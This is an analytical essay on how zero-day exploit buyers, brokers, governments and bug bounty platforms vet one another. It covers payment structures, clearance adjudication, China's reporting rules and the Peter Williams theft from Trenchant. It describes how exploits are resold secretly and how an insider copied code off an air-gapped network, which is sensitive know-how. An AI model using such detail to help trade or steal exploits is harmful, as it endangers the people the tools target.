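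Buyers check sellers largely by reputation. Toropov had reported dozens of bugs to two well-known purchase programmes since 2011, which was some evidence of his skill. The Register's *So you've got a zero-day* (2018) explains that brokers keep researchers' identities secret, so a buyer who goes through a broker may not have even that evidence. Netragard's contract did not require the company to name its developers, although it did forbid the buyer to poach them.

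Hacking Team tried to bypass the dealers by recruiting at a conference in Singapore, where it signed a consulting agreement with Eugene Ching. According to Tsyrklevich, Ching also tested and fixed zero-day exploits that Singapore's army bought, presumably as part of his military service. This was an obvious conflict of interest, and testing his skill would not have revealed it.

### Price and exclusivity

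Miller could only guess at a fair price. Based on the figures he collected, an Internet Explorer flaw might be worth anywhere from $5,000 to $250,000. The Hacking Team emails contain more detail, but Tsyrklevich warns that asking prices are a poor guide because many listed exploits never sell. Vulnerabilities Brokerage International (VBI), another broker, cut its price for a Windows exploit from $150,000 to $95,000, and even then Hacking Team apparently didn't buy it.

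A seller can charge more for an exploit by promising not to sell it to anyone else. Toropov charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale, while VBI took only 20% off a Firefox exploit for a buyer who accepted a non-exclusive sale. To earn more than one exclusive sale would bring, a seller needs four non-exclusive buyers at Toropov's ratio but only two at VBI's. Tsyrklevich takes Toropov's low non-exclusive prices as a sign that he often sold the same exploit more than once.

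Buyers can hardly check a promise of exclusivity, because a seller can delete every file and still remember the flaw. Miller notes that a contract might require a refund if the seller reveals it, but the buyer would struggle to prove a secret second sale, or a report to the vendor under another name. Toropov left a trace in April 2014, when Netragard's catalogue described a Flash exploit in the same words he had used with Hacking Team. He was free to offer it elsewhere because his sales to Hacking Team were not exclusive. A buyer who had paid triple for exclusivity would have needed similar luck to discover that the exploit was also being offered to others.

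Code shared among buyers can also expose one buyer through another. The antivirus company Kaspersky published a report on what it thought was a payload used by Hacking Team. The code was actually a component that the exploit dealer VUPEN included with some of its products, so the evidence pointed to several of VUPEN's customers at once.

### Payment in stages

Buyers protect themselves by paying in instalments that stop if the software vendor fixes the flaw. The Register gives the usual terms as half up front, a quarter after 30 days and a quarter after 60. Netragard used a similar split for exploits costing more than $40,000, and VBI proposed half up front and the rest over four months.

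Toropov's sales to Hacking Team show how hard it is to predict how long an exploit will last. His first Flash exploit lasted about a year and a half. Adobe fixed the flaw behind the third within a month, and he replaced the exploit free of charge. The second exploit and the replacement stayed secret until Hacking Team failed to protect its own files and its leaked emails exposed them.

Consider a larger contract, with invented terms. The buyer pays Mara $500,000 at once and promises another $500,000 in 12 monthly payments of about $41,667, which stop when the vendor fixes the flaw. Assume a 3% chance each month that someone discovers the flaw and the vendor fixes it. Mara receives the first monthly payment with probability 0.97, the second with probability 0.97², and so on. On average, the later payments are worth:

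$41,667 × (0.97 + 0.97² + … + 0.97¹²) ≈ $412,000

If the buyer secretly resells the exploit, more people use it and the monthly chance of discovery rises to 6%. Mara's expected total falls to about $342,000, and her chance of receiving all 12 payments falls from 69% to 48%. The resale costs her about $70,000 on average, which the buyer saves in addition to collecting the resale price. The buyer also loses the exploit sooner, which should deter an agency that wants to use it for years but matters much less to a broker that has already sold it on.

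The 3% is an assumption, equivalent to about 31% a year. At the older RAND estimate of 5.7% a year, the later payments would be worth about $484,000, but the risk is probably higher for an exploit in active use.

Mara can see that the vendor has shipped a fix, but not what led to it. The vendor's own engineers or another researcher may have found the flaw, or the first customer may have exposed it by using the exploit carelessly. Suppose that when she signed, she put the chance of a secret resale at 20%. If the vendor fixes the flaw in the fourth month, she should raise that estimate only to about 31%, which is far too low to accuse anyone.

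The instalments are also a weak check on Mara. If she breaks a promise of exclusivity and resells the exploit, she loses the same $70,000 or so from the first contract. At Toropov's ratio, an exploit worth $1 million on exclusive terms would sell to an ordinary buyer for about $333,000, so she would profit from cheating unless the first buyer found out.

A shorter payment schedule would reduce Mara's risk. If the same $1 million were paid on The Register's terms, the buyer's resale would cost her about $22,000. Toropov asked Hacking Team for the whole price at once and offered in return to replace any exploit that stopped working within two months. Hacking Team was wary of giving up its instalments. Mara could not make Toropov's offer because she has no spare exploit.

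### Middlemen and resale

Several brokers may stand between Mara and the agency that uses her work. DeSombre Bernsen's study, published by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, examines how this affects the American market. She interviewed about thirty people between December 2024 and March 2025, including founders of vulnerability research companies, US acquisition officials, and current and former intelligence officials. Many of them remained anonymous.

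She often had more than one source for a claim, but many of her sources were current or former colleagues. One was her husband, who runs a US military research programme that the study discusses. She acknowledges that the findings reflect her biases and affiliations. Founders who sell exploits also have an interest in blaming middlemen for high prices.

A former White House cyber official told her that a researcher who doesn't know the going rate might sell a good bug for $100,000, and that the final customer might pay $750,000 to $1 million for it. These figures are one person's illustration and do not separate the middlemen's profit from the cost of turning a bug into a dependable product. Several interviewees agreed that middlemen make exploits more expensive, and the study concludes that middlemen also erode trust between buyers and sellers. A buyer who finds that someone else has the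 same exploit has only the seller's word that the bug was discovered independently (a "bug collision") and that the exploit was not resold.

The study describes income in this trade as highly irregular. A company may depend on one or two sales a year, and a single faulty bug may bankrupt a small one. Some agencies refuse to say which products they want to attack, because that might reveal their targets, so companies build exploits that nobody buys. Other agencies resent sharing a supplier, so their suppliers avoid selling even unrelated exploits to a second agency. A company that is running out of money therefore has a reason not to vet its next customer closely.

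DeSombre Bernsen proposes a government-sponsored broker inside a federally funded research and development centre, an independent institution that does research for US agencies. The broker would buy exploits directly from researchers, including those in friendly countries, pay on a more predictable schedule and distribute the exploits to agencies according to need.

Under the proposal, Mara would know whom she was dealing with and could be fairly sure of getting paid. She would still not learn how agencies used her exploits after the centre distributed them. A dominant official buyer might also push prices down. DeSombre Bernsen's main aim is to secure America's supply of exploits in its competition with China, and any protection for the people whose phones the agencies hack would have to come from other rules.

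A later study, the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts*, drew on interviews in autumn 2025, some with intermediaries. It distinguishes brokers, who often sell a single exploit, from resellers, who repackage whole products and may add training and technical support. Either can lengthen the chain between developer and buyer. For example, the Italian company RCS Lab helped sell Hacking Team's products to government agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan. A researcher who investigated only Hacking Team could easily have missed this.

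Google infers an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits from the spread of the Coruna kit. Resale is plausible, but theft or a leak could also explain the spread. Peter Williams, for example, sold exploits from the US defence contractor L3Harris to a Russian broker without the company's consent. After his case, Lawfare expected governments to press for stronger personnel security.

### What brokers say about their customers

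Netragard says on its website that its exploit programme sells only to "National" buyers, which it distinguishes from international and black-market ones. It says that any broker who doesn't thoroughly vet customers is operating irresponsibly, but also that what customers do with the exploits is "none of our business". The two positions are compatible only if vetting covers who the customer is but not how they use the exploits.

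The Hacking Team emails make it possible to compare a broker's policy with its practice. Netragard claimed to sell only to buyers based in the United States. Hacking Team, an Italian company, bought through a US representative, and Tsyrklevich found that Netragard knew and agreed. According to emails from February 2015, Netragard still would not sell outside the country. In March its founder, Adriel Desautels, wrote that the company had been "quietly changing our internal customer policies" and was comfortable dealing with Hacking Team directly. He added that he understood who Hacking Team's customers were.

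Citizen Lab, a research group, reported in 2012 that someone had used Hacking Team's software against activists in the United Arab Emirates, so Netragard could have known part of the company's record before it began working with it. Tsyrklevich found that such reports did little harm to Hacking Team's relations with its suppliers and even brought it some business. Desautels said after the leak that he had closed the exploit programme, but he later restarted it.

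Other dealers were more open about the limits of their control. Thomas Lim, who founded the Singaporean exploit firm COSEINC, said in a 2014 podcast that China's military was unlikely to deal with a foreign company directly but could use a third party. DeSombre Bernsen quotes him as saying he would have no problem selling to the Chinese government.

An outsider can confirm that a broker exists, who its registered officers are and whether courts or researchers have linked it to abuses. Customer lists, resale terms and refused sales are normally private, and Hacking Team's became public only through a break-in. The Atlantic Council compares the exploit market with other trades that use intermediaries, such as the diamond trade. Rules in some of those trades require dealers to identify their customers, disclose a company's real owners and document each transfer. The Council finds that exploit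 vendors and intermediaries still report very little of this information.

### The IRIS C2 case

A newcomer has even less of a record to examine. On 8 July 2026 Krebs on Security (2026), a news site, reported on IRIS C2, a Virginia company that was offering $10,000 to $7 million for zero-day exploits, including unfinished parts of exploit chains. The site first heard of the company from someone at a regional security conference, who said the company's people were pestering attendees to sell their research.

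Public records led to the people behind IRIS C2. A contracting website linked it to Calvexa Group, which had registered as a federal contractor but had no visible direct contracts with the government. Calvexa's incorporation papers listed an address occupied by the lobbyist Jack Burkman. Burkman referred questions to his longtime associate Jacob Wohl, who gave an interview about the company.

Several US states had prosecuted both men over robocalls that spread false claims about voting by mail. In 2022, each pleaded guilty in Ohio to a felony count of telecommunications fraud. Wohl had also pleaded guilty in California in 2019 to four felony counts of selling unregistered securities. Krebs on Security cites a Politico report that the two had run an earlier company under false names, and that some employees learned their real identities only after leaving.

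Wohl said Burkman was not involved in the day-to-day running of IRIS C2, which had begun in penetration testing and now sold phone-hacking services to the government. He mentioned federal contracts several times but said he could not give details. He said the company had about 40 staff, none of whom could list the job on LinkedIn, for security reasons. He had no formal training in computing and described himself as largely self-taught.

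The convictions, the registration and the advertised prices are documented, but Wohl is the only source for the claims about staff and government work. It is unknown whether IRIS C2 has millions of dollars to spend or has ever paid for an exploit. Krebs on Security presents the company as dubious, which is a reasonable inference from the founders' history, but nothing in the article shows that the founders cheated an exploit seller.

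A genuine supplier might also have no visible contracts, because small companies often sell to the US government through larger contractors and many exploit contracts are classified. The company's registration is weak evidence in its favour, since a business can register without winning any work. Wohl's refusal to name customers is also weak evidence, because an honest contractor might have to refuse too.

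Mara is the kind of seller Wohl described. His example was someone who finds a flaw in a phone's media decoder and brings the company an unfinished exploit, which its engineers then make reliable. Mara would have to reveal the flaw to the company before that work could start, and no outsider has confirmed that the company has the money or the engineers.

### What to ask a buyer

Mara should ask her questions before she describes the flaw in detail, while she can still protect herself by refusing to sell. She can check some of the answers herself but can only get the others in writing.

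| Subject | Question | Useful evidence | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Who owns and controls the company, under their legal names? | Incorporation papers, identity documents, court records | An owner who acts through someone else |
| Funding | Is the money available now, and whose is it? | Full price deposited with an independent third party before testing | The original source of the money |
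| Customers | Who will receive the exploit first? | Confirmation from an official whom Mara reaches through the agency's published number | Classified contracts and later customers |
| Resale | May the buyer sell, lend or share it? | A written ban, or a duty to name each new recipient | A secret transfer |
| Legal authority | Which laws allow this sale and the customer's intended use? | A written legal basis that Mara's own lawyer has reviewed | Use outside that authority |

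The easiest thing to check about a buyer is whether it has the money. Miller argued in 2007 that the trade needed trusted third parties to hold the money and confirm that the exploit works, though he warned that such a service would face its own legal questions. A deposit would expose a buyer that can't afford the prices it advertises, but not a well-funded one that is lying about its customers.

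Mara should expect buyers to refuse to say who their customers are, and she can't tell an honest refusal from a bluff. She can ask for a larger first payment to cover the financial risk, but that doesn't make the buyer any less likely to pass the exploit to someone she would have refused to sell to.

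## How governments vet the people who do offensive work

A security researcher can avoid brokers by working for an intelligence agency or one of its contractors. The employer will still care whether the researcher's exploits work, but it will also want to know about debts, relatives abroad and any past unauthorized access to computer systems. In the United States, it usually learns this through a security clearance investigation.

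### From application to decision

An agency or contractor has to sponsor Mara for a clearance, and only for work that needs one. With rare exceptions, she also has to be a US citizen. She then fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, finances, drug use, mental health and police record. The government added three questions about computer systems in late 2009, according to ClearanceJobs (2010), a news and recruitment site for people with clearances. She now has to say whether, in the past seven years, she has entered a system without permission, tampered with one, or brought in or removed hardware or software against the rules.

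Investigators compare an applicant's answers with police, court and credit records. For a top-secret clearance, they also interview the applicant in person and talk to people who know the applicant, such as colleagues and neighbours. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph test.

An adjudicator then decides whether to grant clearance, using the 13 guidelines in Directive 4. The Security Executive Agent (2017), the official in charge of US clearance policy, issued the directive. The guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology.

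The adjudicator weighs everything reliable that is known about Mara, good and bad, without using a points system. The directive calls this the *whole-person concept*. If she did something worrying, the adjudicator considers how serious and how recent it was, how old she was, why she did it, whether anyone could use it to put pressure on her and whether she is likely to do it again. A single serious problem or a pattern of small ones can be enough for a refusal. The adjudicator can also approve her with a warning, or with conditions that manage a specific risk. If a refusal is likely, she gets written reasons and a chance to reply.

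Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant. This makes sense for a government protecting secrets, but it means turning away some people who would never have betrayed anyone.

### What the guidelines mean for a hacker

Five of the guidelines are especially relevant to someone who has spent years learning to break into things.

| Guideline | What raises concern | What can mitigate it |
|---|---|---|
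| Criminal conduct | An offence, or credible evidence of one, even without a charge or conviction | A long period without a repeat, coercion by someone else, restitution, a good work record |
| Use of information technology | Entering or altering a system without permission; copying or removing software against the rules | The passage of time, unclear instructions, a minor breach made only to get work done, an accident that the person promptly reported |
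| Finances | Unpaid debts; wealth that known lawful income can't explain | Causes outside the person's control, a repayment plan, proof that the money is lawful |
| Foreign influence | Contacts or property abroad that could divide loyalties or expose the person to pressure; failure to report them | Distant or harmless relationships, deep ties to the United States |
| Outside activities | Work for a foreign person or organisation that conflicts with security duties; failure to disclose it | No real conflict, or giving up the work when told of one |

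One man in the study by Al Alsadi and colleagues kept a flaw in Facebook's chat to himself and used it for about two months. If he were an American applying for a clearance, an adjudicator could treat this as criminal conduct and misuse of information technology, although nobody ever charged him. In his favour, he stopped and now reports flaws publicly. If enough years have passed, he might well get the clearance.

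However, the adjudicator would probably know about the Facebook flaw only if he mentioned it. A records check finds arrests and lawsuits, and there were apparently none. An applicant who admits to an old intrusion gives the government evidence against himself, so he may look worse than one who lies. The Security Executive Agent acknowledges that the process depends on applicants providing information about themselves, and tries to discourage lying by treating deliberate falsification as a serious concern in itself. This deters applicants who expect to be caught, but does much less to stop someone from hiding an intrusion that left no trace.

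The guideline on information technology also covers conduct at work. ClearanceJobs' *Misuse of Information Technology and Your Security Clearance* (2025) warns that many clearance holders wrongly think computer violations concern only their employer, when even an unintentional one can put a clearance at risk. In 2010, the site's main warning to applicants was that the rule against copying software might apply to people who had shared music files. A rule that broad will catch many harmless people, and adjudicators have to rely on the mitigating conditions to identify them.

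Foreign ties are hard to avoid in vulnerability research because the conferences, contests and vendors are international. If Samsung pays a researcher with a security clearance for a bug she found at the weekend, she has arguably worked for a foreign organisation. She should tell her security officer, who will probably see no conflict. The same payment from a broker with unknown customers would be much harder to explain.

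The Security Executive Agent acknowledges that "there is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." An adjudicator can therefore find reasons to distrust Mara, but can only infer that she is trustworthy from the absence of such reasons.

### Checks after the decision

The government used to fully reinvestigate security clearance holders every few years. It has replaced this with *continuous vetting*, in which automated systems regularly search criminal, financial and other records for new information about everyone enrolled. An arrest or a large unpaid debt produces an alert, and an official decides whether it matters.

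The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most US clearances, announced in May 2026 that contractors' staff no longer need periodic reinvestigations (DCSA, 2026). Instead, they submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their level of clearance. Automated checks should catch an arrest far sooner than the old system did. But they only find things that somebody has recorded, and a secret sale for cryptocurrency may produce no record that the checks cover.

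The rest of the vetting depends on what people report. Clearance holders must report various changes in their lives, including foreign contacts, and those with access to the most sensitive material must also report unusual gains of $10,000 or more. When something worrying comes out, the adjudicator considers whether the person volunteered it, answered questions truthfully and sought help.

Contractors complain that the system is slow and that information doesn't reach them. In March 2026, an industry representative said at a public meeting of NISPPAC, a committee that advises the US government on industrial security, that decisions were taking longer. She also asked what had happened to a policy on sharing information about insider threats (NISPPAC, 2026). If an agency learns something worrying about an engineer and doesn't tell the employer, the engineer may keep full access to the employer's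 code.

### Lighter checks for outsiders

Governments also want help from people without security clearances. The Pentagon ran its first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, in the spring of 2016. More than 1,400 people registered to attack a few of its public websites, and they found 138 valid flaws. Participants had to be eligible to work in the United States and could not be on the Treasury's sanctions list. To be paid for a qualifying report, they also had to pass a basic criminal background check.

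That check came after the hacker had tested the site and reported the flaw, so it did more to keep the Pentagon from paying a criminal than to protect its websites. The Pentagon protected its systems mainly by limiting the targets to public sites, which strangers could already attack, and leaving out sensitive systems. Later in 2016 it published a disclosure policy that lets anyone report flaws in its public websites. The policy requires no background check and offers no payment.

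Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, announced its Vulnerability Research Initiative in July 2025. Through it, the NCSC asks outside experts to examine products it cares about and report what flaws they find, how to fix them, and what tools and methods they used. An NCSC team sets the tasks and follows the work. People who want to take part write in with their skills and areas of interest.

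The NCSC says little in public about how it vets these partners. A researcher on such a project may know about only one product, which limits the damage if the NCSC chooses a partner badly. But she could still find a serious flaw, and the NCSC has to trust her not to sell it elsewhere.

### China's reporting rules and contractors

China focuses more on controlling who receives a finding. Since September 2021, companies that make network products have had to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The rules only encourage individual researchers to report to the ministry, but they forbid sharing unpublished flaws with anyone abroad except the product's maker. In 2023, researchers at the Atlantic Council traced how the reports can reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

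Suppose Mara lived in Shanghai and reported her flaw to a phone maker that has to follow these rules. If the company took as long as Samsung did with the Dolby flaw, the government would know about Mara's flaw for about 137 days before the first fix. An intelligence agency might get a usable zero-day from her report even though she had followed coordinated disclosure.

Chinese officials take the reporting duty seriously. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used in a huge number of products, and reported it to the volunteers who maintain it. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not also promptly told the government.

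Mandatory reporting has an advantage over vetting because nobody has to judge a researcher's character. But it can't be enforced against a researcher who tells nobody about a vulnerability. A proposed Russian law would have the same weakness. Lawmakers there were working on a bill in October 2025 that would make individual researchers as well as companies report all vulnerabilities to the state, according to Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*.

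China's buying is decentralised too. DeSombre Bernsen found that the state outsources whole hacking operations, uses shorter contract cycles than the United States and gets more use out of exploits for flaws that vendors have already fixed. The contractor i-Soon is the best-documented example. In March 2025, US prosecutors charged eight of its employees and said the company had dealt with at least 43 bureaus of the state security and police ministries. They said it sometimes broke into systems on its own initiative and then tried to sell what it had stolen to a bureau, and that it charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox.

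A bureau that buys a stolen inbox can see what it is getting, so it has less need to know who did the work. This lets small firms enter the market easily and probably helps China use talent that would wait years under American procurement rules. It also lets many more people see secret operations. In February 2024 someone posted a large collection of i-Soon's internal chats and sales documents online. Nobody has publicly established who did it, though a disgruntled insider is a plausible guess.

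### Peter Williams's record before the thefts

Peter Williams, who committed the most serious known betrayal in this trade, had a background that would have reassured almost any adjudicator. Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* gives the fullest account of his career. Williams, an Australian, worked for the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), his country's equivalent of the NSA, from around 2007 to the mid-2010s. In 2008 and 2009 he was in a section that examined security products before Australia approved them for its classified networks. His wife worked in the same section. He had also served in the air force reserves, and he said most of his friends came from intelligence or cybersecurity.

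In 2016 he joined one of two firms that the defence contractor L3Harris bought in 2018 and merged into Trenchant, a subsidiary that builds exploits for the Five Eyes governments. He moved to its Washington office on a work visa in July 2023 and became general manager in October 2024.

It is unclear which government, if any, was vetting Williams by then. An FBI official quoted in the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* called his employer a "cleared defense contractor", but that describes the company. As a foreigner, Williams could not normally have held a US clearance. Greene's *Peter Williams*, an article in the Australian newspaper The Nightly, reports that the ASD would not say whether he still had an Australian one. According to the national auditor, ANAO, a single agency has done most Australian vetting since October 2010, but five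 intelligence and law enforcement bodies are exempt. Williams started at the ASD before the change.

Williams's lawyer also argued that the stolen tools were commercial products, not classified ones, and that Trenchant could sell them without the government's permission. The Department of Justice says they were meant only for the US government and selected allies. Both statements could be true, because a company can restrict who buys an unclassified product. The case therefore does not clearly show that the US clearance system failed. It is better evidence that a distinguished record does little to predict what someone will do later.

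Williams told the court that he began to suffer from depression and anxiety in early 2020. His wife wrote that she had urged him to cut back on work and that he refused. A vetting officer who interviewed her at the right moment might have heard about this, but it would have been weak evidence, because many exhausted managers never steal anything. US adjudicators are not allowed to hold mental health counselling alone against anyone, partly so that people aren't afraid to seek it, but Williams began treatment only after he had confessed.

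### Eight sales to Operation Zero

In April 2022 Williams opened an encrypted email account under the name John Taylor and wrote to Operation Zero, a Russian exploit broker. *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (Zetter, 2025) draws on facts he admitted in court. His first contract was for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. The broker would pay more after confirming that the exploit worked, and more again if he kept it working after software updates. One contract included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

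He signed a separate contract for each of eight exploits or exploit components. The largest, signed in December 2023, was for $2 million, in line with prices Operation Zero had advertised that September. The contracts were worth more than $4 million in total, but he received only about $1.3 million. The rest depended largely on later payments, an arrangement that leaves sellers exposed.

Operation Zero is the trading name of Matrix LLC, a St Petersburg company owned by Sergey Zelenyuk. It has described itself as the only Russian-based platform for buying zero-days, and in 2023 it offered between $200,000 and $20 million for some mobile phone exploits, which it said were for a customer in a non-NATO country. Its advertised customers include the Russian government. The US Treasury sanctioned Zelenyuk and the company in February 2026. Zetter reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's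 Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* that the Treasury also named a suspected member of the Trickbot ransomware gang among those who had helped Zelenyuk.

Nobody has shown whether the broker knew who "John Taylor" was. It tested the code before paying, so it didn't need to know. A Western agency offered the same exploit by a stranger would have had reason to worry that it was stolen, but a Russian buyer had much less reason to care and may have seen a stolen Western tool as a bonus.

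Williams's lawyer said that prosecutors had no evidence that he knew or intended the tools to reach the Russian government. This is a weak defence for a man with his experience, since the broker he sold to, Operation Zero, advertised its connection to that government. He also learned at some point that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero, and he made at least one more sale afterwards. The Treasury confirmed that Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", in a statement quoted in The Stack's *L3Harris manager sold 8 hacking tools made for US*.

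Some people have wondered whether one of those tools was part of Coruna, the iPhone kit that ended up with Chinese criminals. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report in which two former L3Harris employees said that Trenchant had built at least part of the kit. Prosecutors have never said publicly what the eight items do, so any link between Williams and Coruna remains a guess.

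### Money as a warning sign

Williams and his brother told the court that Williams had been under financial pressure, and his wife described him as the family's only earner. Prosecutors replied that Trenchant had paid him more than $2.25 million between 2022 and 2025, including over $775,000 in 2024. They said his motive was "more money, a better lifestyle, bigger home and more jewels."

The two accounts are compatible, because he could have earned a great deal and still spent more. But the letters about his troubles were written to get him a shorter sentence, while his pay and purchases are documented. Prosecutors listed about $1.3 million in luxuries, including a Tesla, a Porsche, a $300,000 down payment on a house and more than $715,000 in holidays.

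His money was the warning sign that vetting was most likely to catch. If taxes took 40% of his pay, he kept about $1.35 million, and those purchases alone would have used up nearly all of it. Anyone who could see all his accounts should have asked how he paid for everything else. But to a colleague, a Porsche and expensive holidays would have looked normal for an executive on that salary. Continuous vetting might not have helped either, because he was not defaulting on debts. He moved the cryptocurrency through several accounts and an exchange that generally didn't ask for customers' identities before paying it into his bank accounts in the United States and Australia.

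His dealings with a foreign broker also clearly fell under the guidelines on foreign influence and outside activities. But those guidelines depend on disclosure or detection, and a man using a false name and encrypted email would not have reported the dealings honestly. The thefts lasted about 40 months, so they could all have taken place between two questionnaires under the new American rules, which set them five years apart.

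### How the code left the building

Trenchant kept its exploits on an *air-gapped* network, one with no internet connection. This protects against outside hackers. Williams had "super user" access, so he could see both the tools and the logs of what people did on the network. He copied code to a portable hard drive in the Washington and Sydney offices, moved it to a personal computer, removed anything that pointed to him or Trenchant, and sent it on.

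No background check could have revealed which files Williams was copying. Trenchant could have blocked portable drives or required a second person to approve each copy. The NSA announced a similar two-person rule for its system administrators in 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden had copied a vast number of its documents. A super user may be able to switch off a block, or persuade a subordinate to accept his explanation for a log entry, so the second person has to be independent of him. Williams had apparently written some of the code himself, so even with these controls he could have rebuilt at least part of that work from memory.

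The company learned of the leak in October 2024, when the FBI warned it that a foreign broker had some of its code. Trenchant opened an internal inquiry and had Williams, who became general manager that month, oversee the person conducting it. The inquiry concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network, apart from a former employee who had improperly used an air-gapped device to go online. Trenchant gave these findings to the FBI in November.

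This was a failure to divide authority, and preventing it required no special insight into Williams. He could have taken the code, so he should have been among the first suspects, however good his record was. Having the investigator report to L3Harris's lawyers or board would at least have kept a suspect from overseeing the investigation.

The FBI ran its own investigation. In June 2025 Williams signed a $500,000 contract for the eighth item and delivered the code, days before a voluntary interview with agents on 2 July. He told them the most likely culprit was someone with access to the secure network who had downloaded the material to a phone or external drive, which was how he had taken it himself. On 6 August the agents showed him his contracts, his cryptocurrency receipts and evidence of his anonymous email accounts, and he confessed. A clearance review would have been very unlikely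 to find any of this evidence.

### The employee who lost his job

In February 2025, four months into the internal inquiry, a Trenchant developer went to the London office for what he believed was a team-building exercise. There, Williams told him on a video call that the company suspected him of also working for another firm. The company suspended him, took his devices and later fired him. Colleagues told him afterwards that Trenchant suspected him of leaking Chrome exploits. He told TechCrunch that he had worked only on iPhones, had no access to the Chrome exploits and was a scapegoat.

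Prosecutors largely support the claim that the fired employee took the blame for someone else. They said Williams did nothing to stop a colleague from taking the blame for what he himself had done, according to ClearanceJobs' *U.S. Defense Contractor Faces 87 Months in Prison for Selling Secrets* (2026). Williams's lawyers maintained that the company had fired the employee for misconduct.

There is therefore good evidence that Trenchant suspected an innocent man of Williams's thefts. It is unknown whether Williams deliberately framed him, because the court papers don't address it. It's also unclear whether the stolen tools included any Chrome exploits. The developer is probably not the "former employee" in the inquiry's findings, because he still worked at Trenchant when it gave those findings to the FBI.

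The episode shows a danger of insider investigations that clearance rules can make worse. If any doubt counts against the employee, whoever controls the inquiry can ruin a colleague with little evidence. Someone above Williams needed to check whether the developer had access to the files he was accused of taking.

### The sentence and the disputed loss

Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets. On 24 February 2026, Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison. Prosecutors had requested nine years. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* quotes her as saying that such a theft "necessarily implicates national security". CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* notes that prosecutors did not accuse Trenchant or L3Harris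 of wrongdoing.

The widely reported loss of $35 million appears to come from Williams. In one of his FBI interviews in the summer of 2025, he estimated that just two of the stolen items were worth about that much. Prosecutors later used the number against him, and he accepted it in his plea agreement. Prosecutors then asked the court to make him repay all of it.

The court cancelled a closed hearing, planned for May 2026, at which the companies could have discussed their losses. Instead, it ordered Williams to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million, on top of $1.3 million he already owed, according to Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. The $11.3 million total is about a third of what prosecutors wanted. The companies' figures are sealed, so outsiders can't tell whether $10 million reflects their actual losses. Neither number includes the harm to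 people whose phones or computers were attacked with the tools.

### Can governments keep this work in-house?

Uren argues that the case shouldn't lead governments to stop trusting contractors with such tools. The NSA uses its exploits cautiously because it needs to keep access to important targets for years, while the FBI works on shorter cases and may have to defend its methods in court. The NSA doesn't want to lend its best exploits to an agency that might use them up on something less important, and many smaller agencies can't afford exploit developers of their own. Private firms supply these agencies with exploits instead.

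The argument is convincing about demand, but it leaves governments depending on companies' internal controls, which the public can't inspect. Trenchant was not the first company to have this problem. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, who has called for more congressional oversight of the industry, pointed to a 2018 case in which a former employee of the Israeli spyware firm NSO Group allegedly stole source code and tried to sell it (Insurance Journal, 2025).

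Moving the work into government would not remove the risk from insiders, as Snowden showed at the NSA. In its directive on clearances, the Security Executive Agent acknowledges that rules and supervision can't make up for a lack of integrity in the person with access to secrets. Williams had been considered trustworthy for about fifteen years when he wrote to Operation Zero. An agency that buys exploits from a contractor could reasonably ask who can copy them, who reads the logs, and who would investigate the contractor's general manager.

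## How security firms and bug bounty platforms vet researchers

Security researchers don't need a security clearance to work for most private customers. They can join a penetration testing firm or look for flaws through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which run bug bounties for other companies. These firms and platforms can't send investigators to talk to a researcher's neighbours, so they buy fairly cheap commercial background checks and rely heavily on watching how the researcher works.

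### The checks, in order

Bug bounty platforms start by checking a researcher's identity. Bugcrowd made this check compulsory in May 2026 for anyone submitting to the bounties it manages, and HackerOne followed in August, according to Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions*. Under HackerOne's *ID Verification* rules, a researcher photographs a physical document, such as a passport, and an outside company called Veriff checks it, usually against a live picture of the researcher's face. Each researcher can verify only one profile and has to repeat the process every year.

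Bugcrowd was worried less about crime than about the masses of poor reports, many written with AI, from people who opened new accounts to get around its bans. An identity check makes it harder for banned people to return, but a dishonest person with a genuine passport will still pass.

Bugcrowd checks researchers against American, EU, Canadian and British sanctions lists and automatically disqualifies people from banned countries. Synack, a US company that runs closed testing programmes, also turns away anyone living in China or Russia, according to one of its job listings. For some government work it accepts only citizens of the Five Eyes countries, according to another listing.

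This screening can catch the wrong people. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, HackerOne withheld payments from Ukrainian researchers, who said the sanctions did not apply to them. The blogger Dissent (2022) relayed their complaints in *Ukrainian hackers say HackerOne is blocking their bug bounty payouts*, and GBHackers' *HackerOne Apologized to Ukrainian Hackers After Blocking their Bounty Payouts* reports that the company's security chief apologised.

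Some clients also want a criminal record check, and HackerOne sells them access to a background-checked tier called Clear. HackerOne says that for an American researcher, a contractor traces past addresses and aliases, then searches local, state and federal criminal records, the sex offender registry and the Treasury's sanctions list. HackerOne's *Background Checks* adds that the check covers the past seven years, is repeated regularly and usually takes no more than four or five days for American researchers. A hacker who has never been prosecuted will pass, and even a conviction does not reliably predict later conduct.

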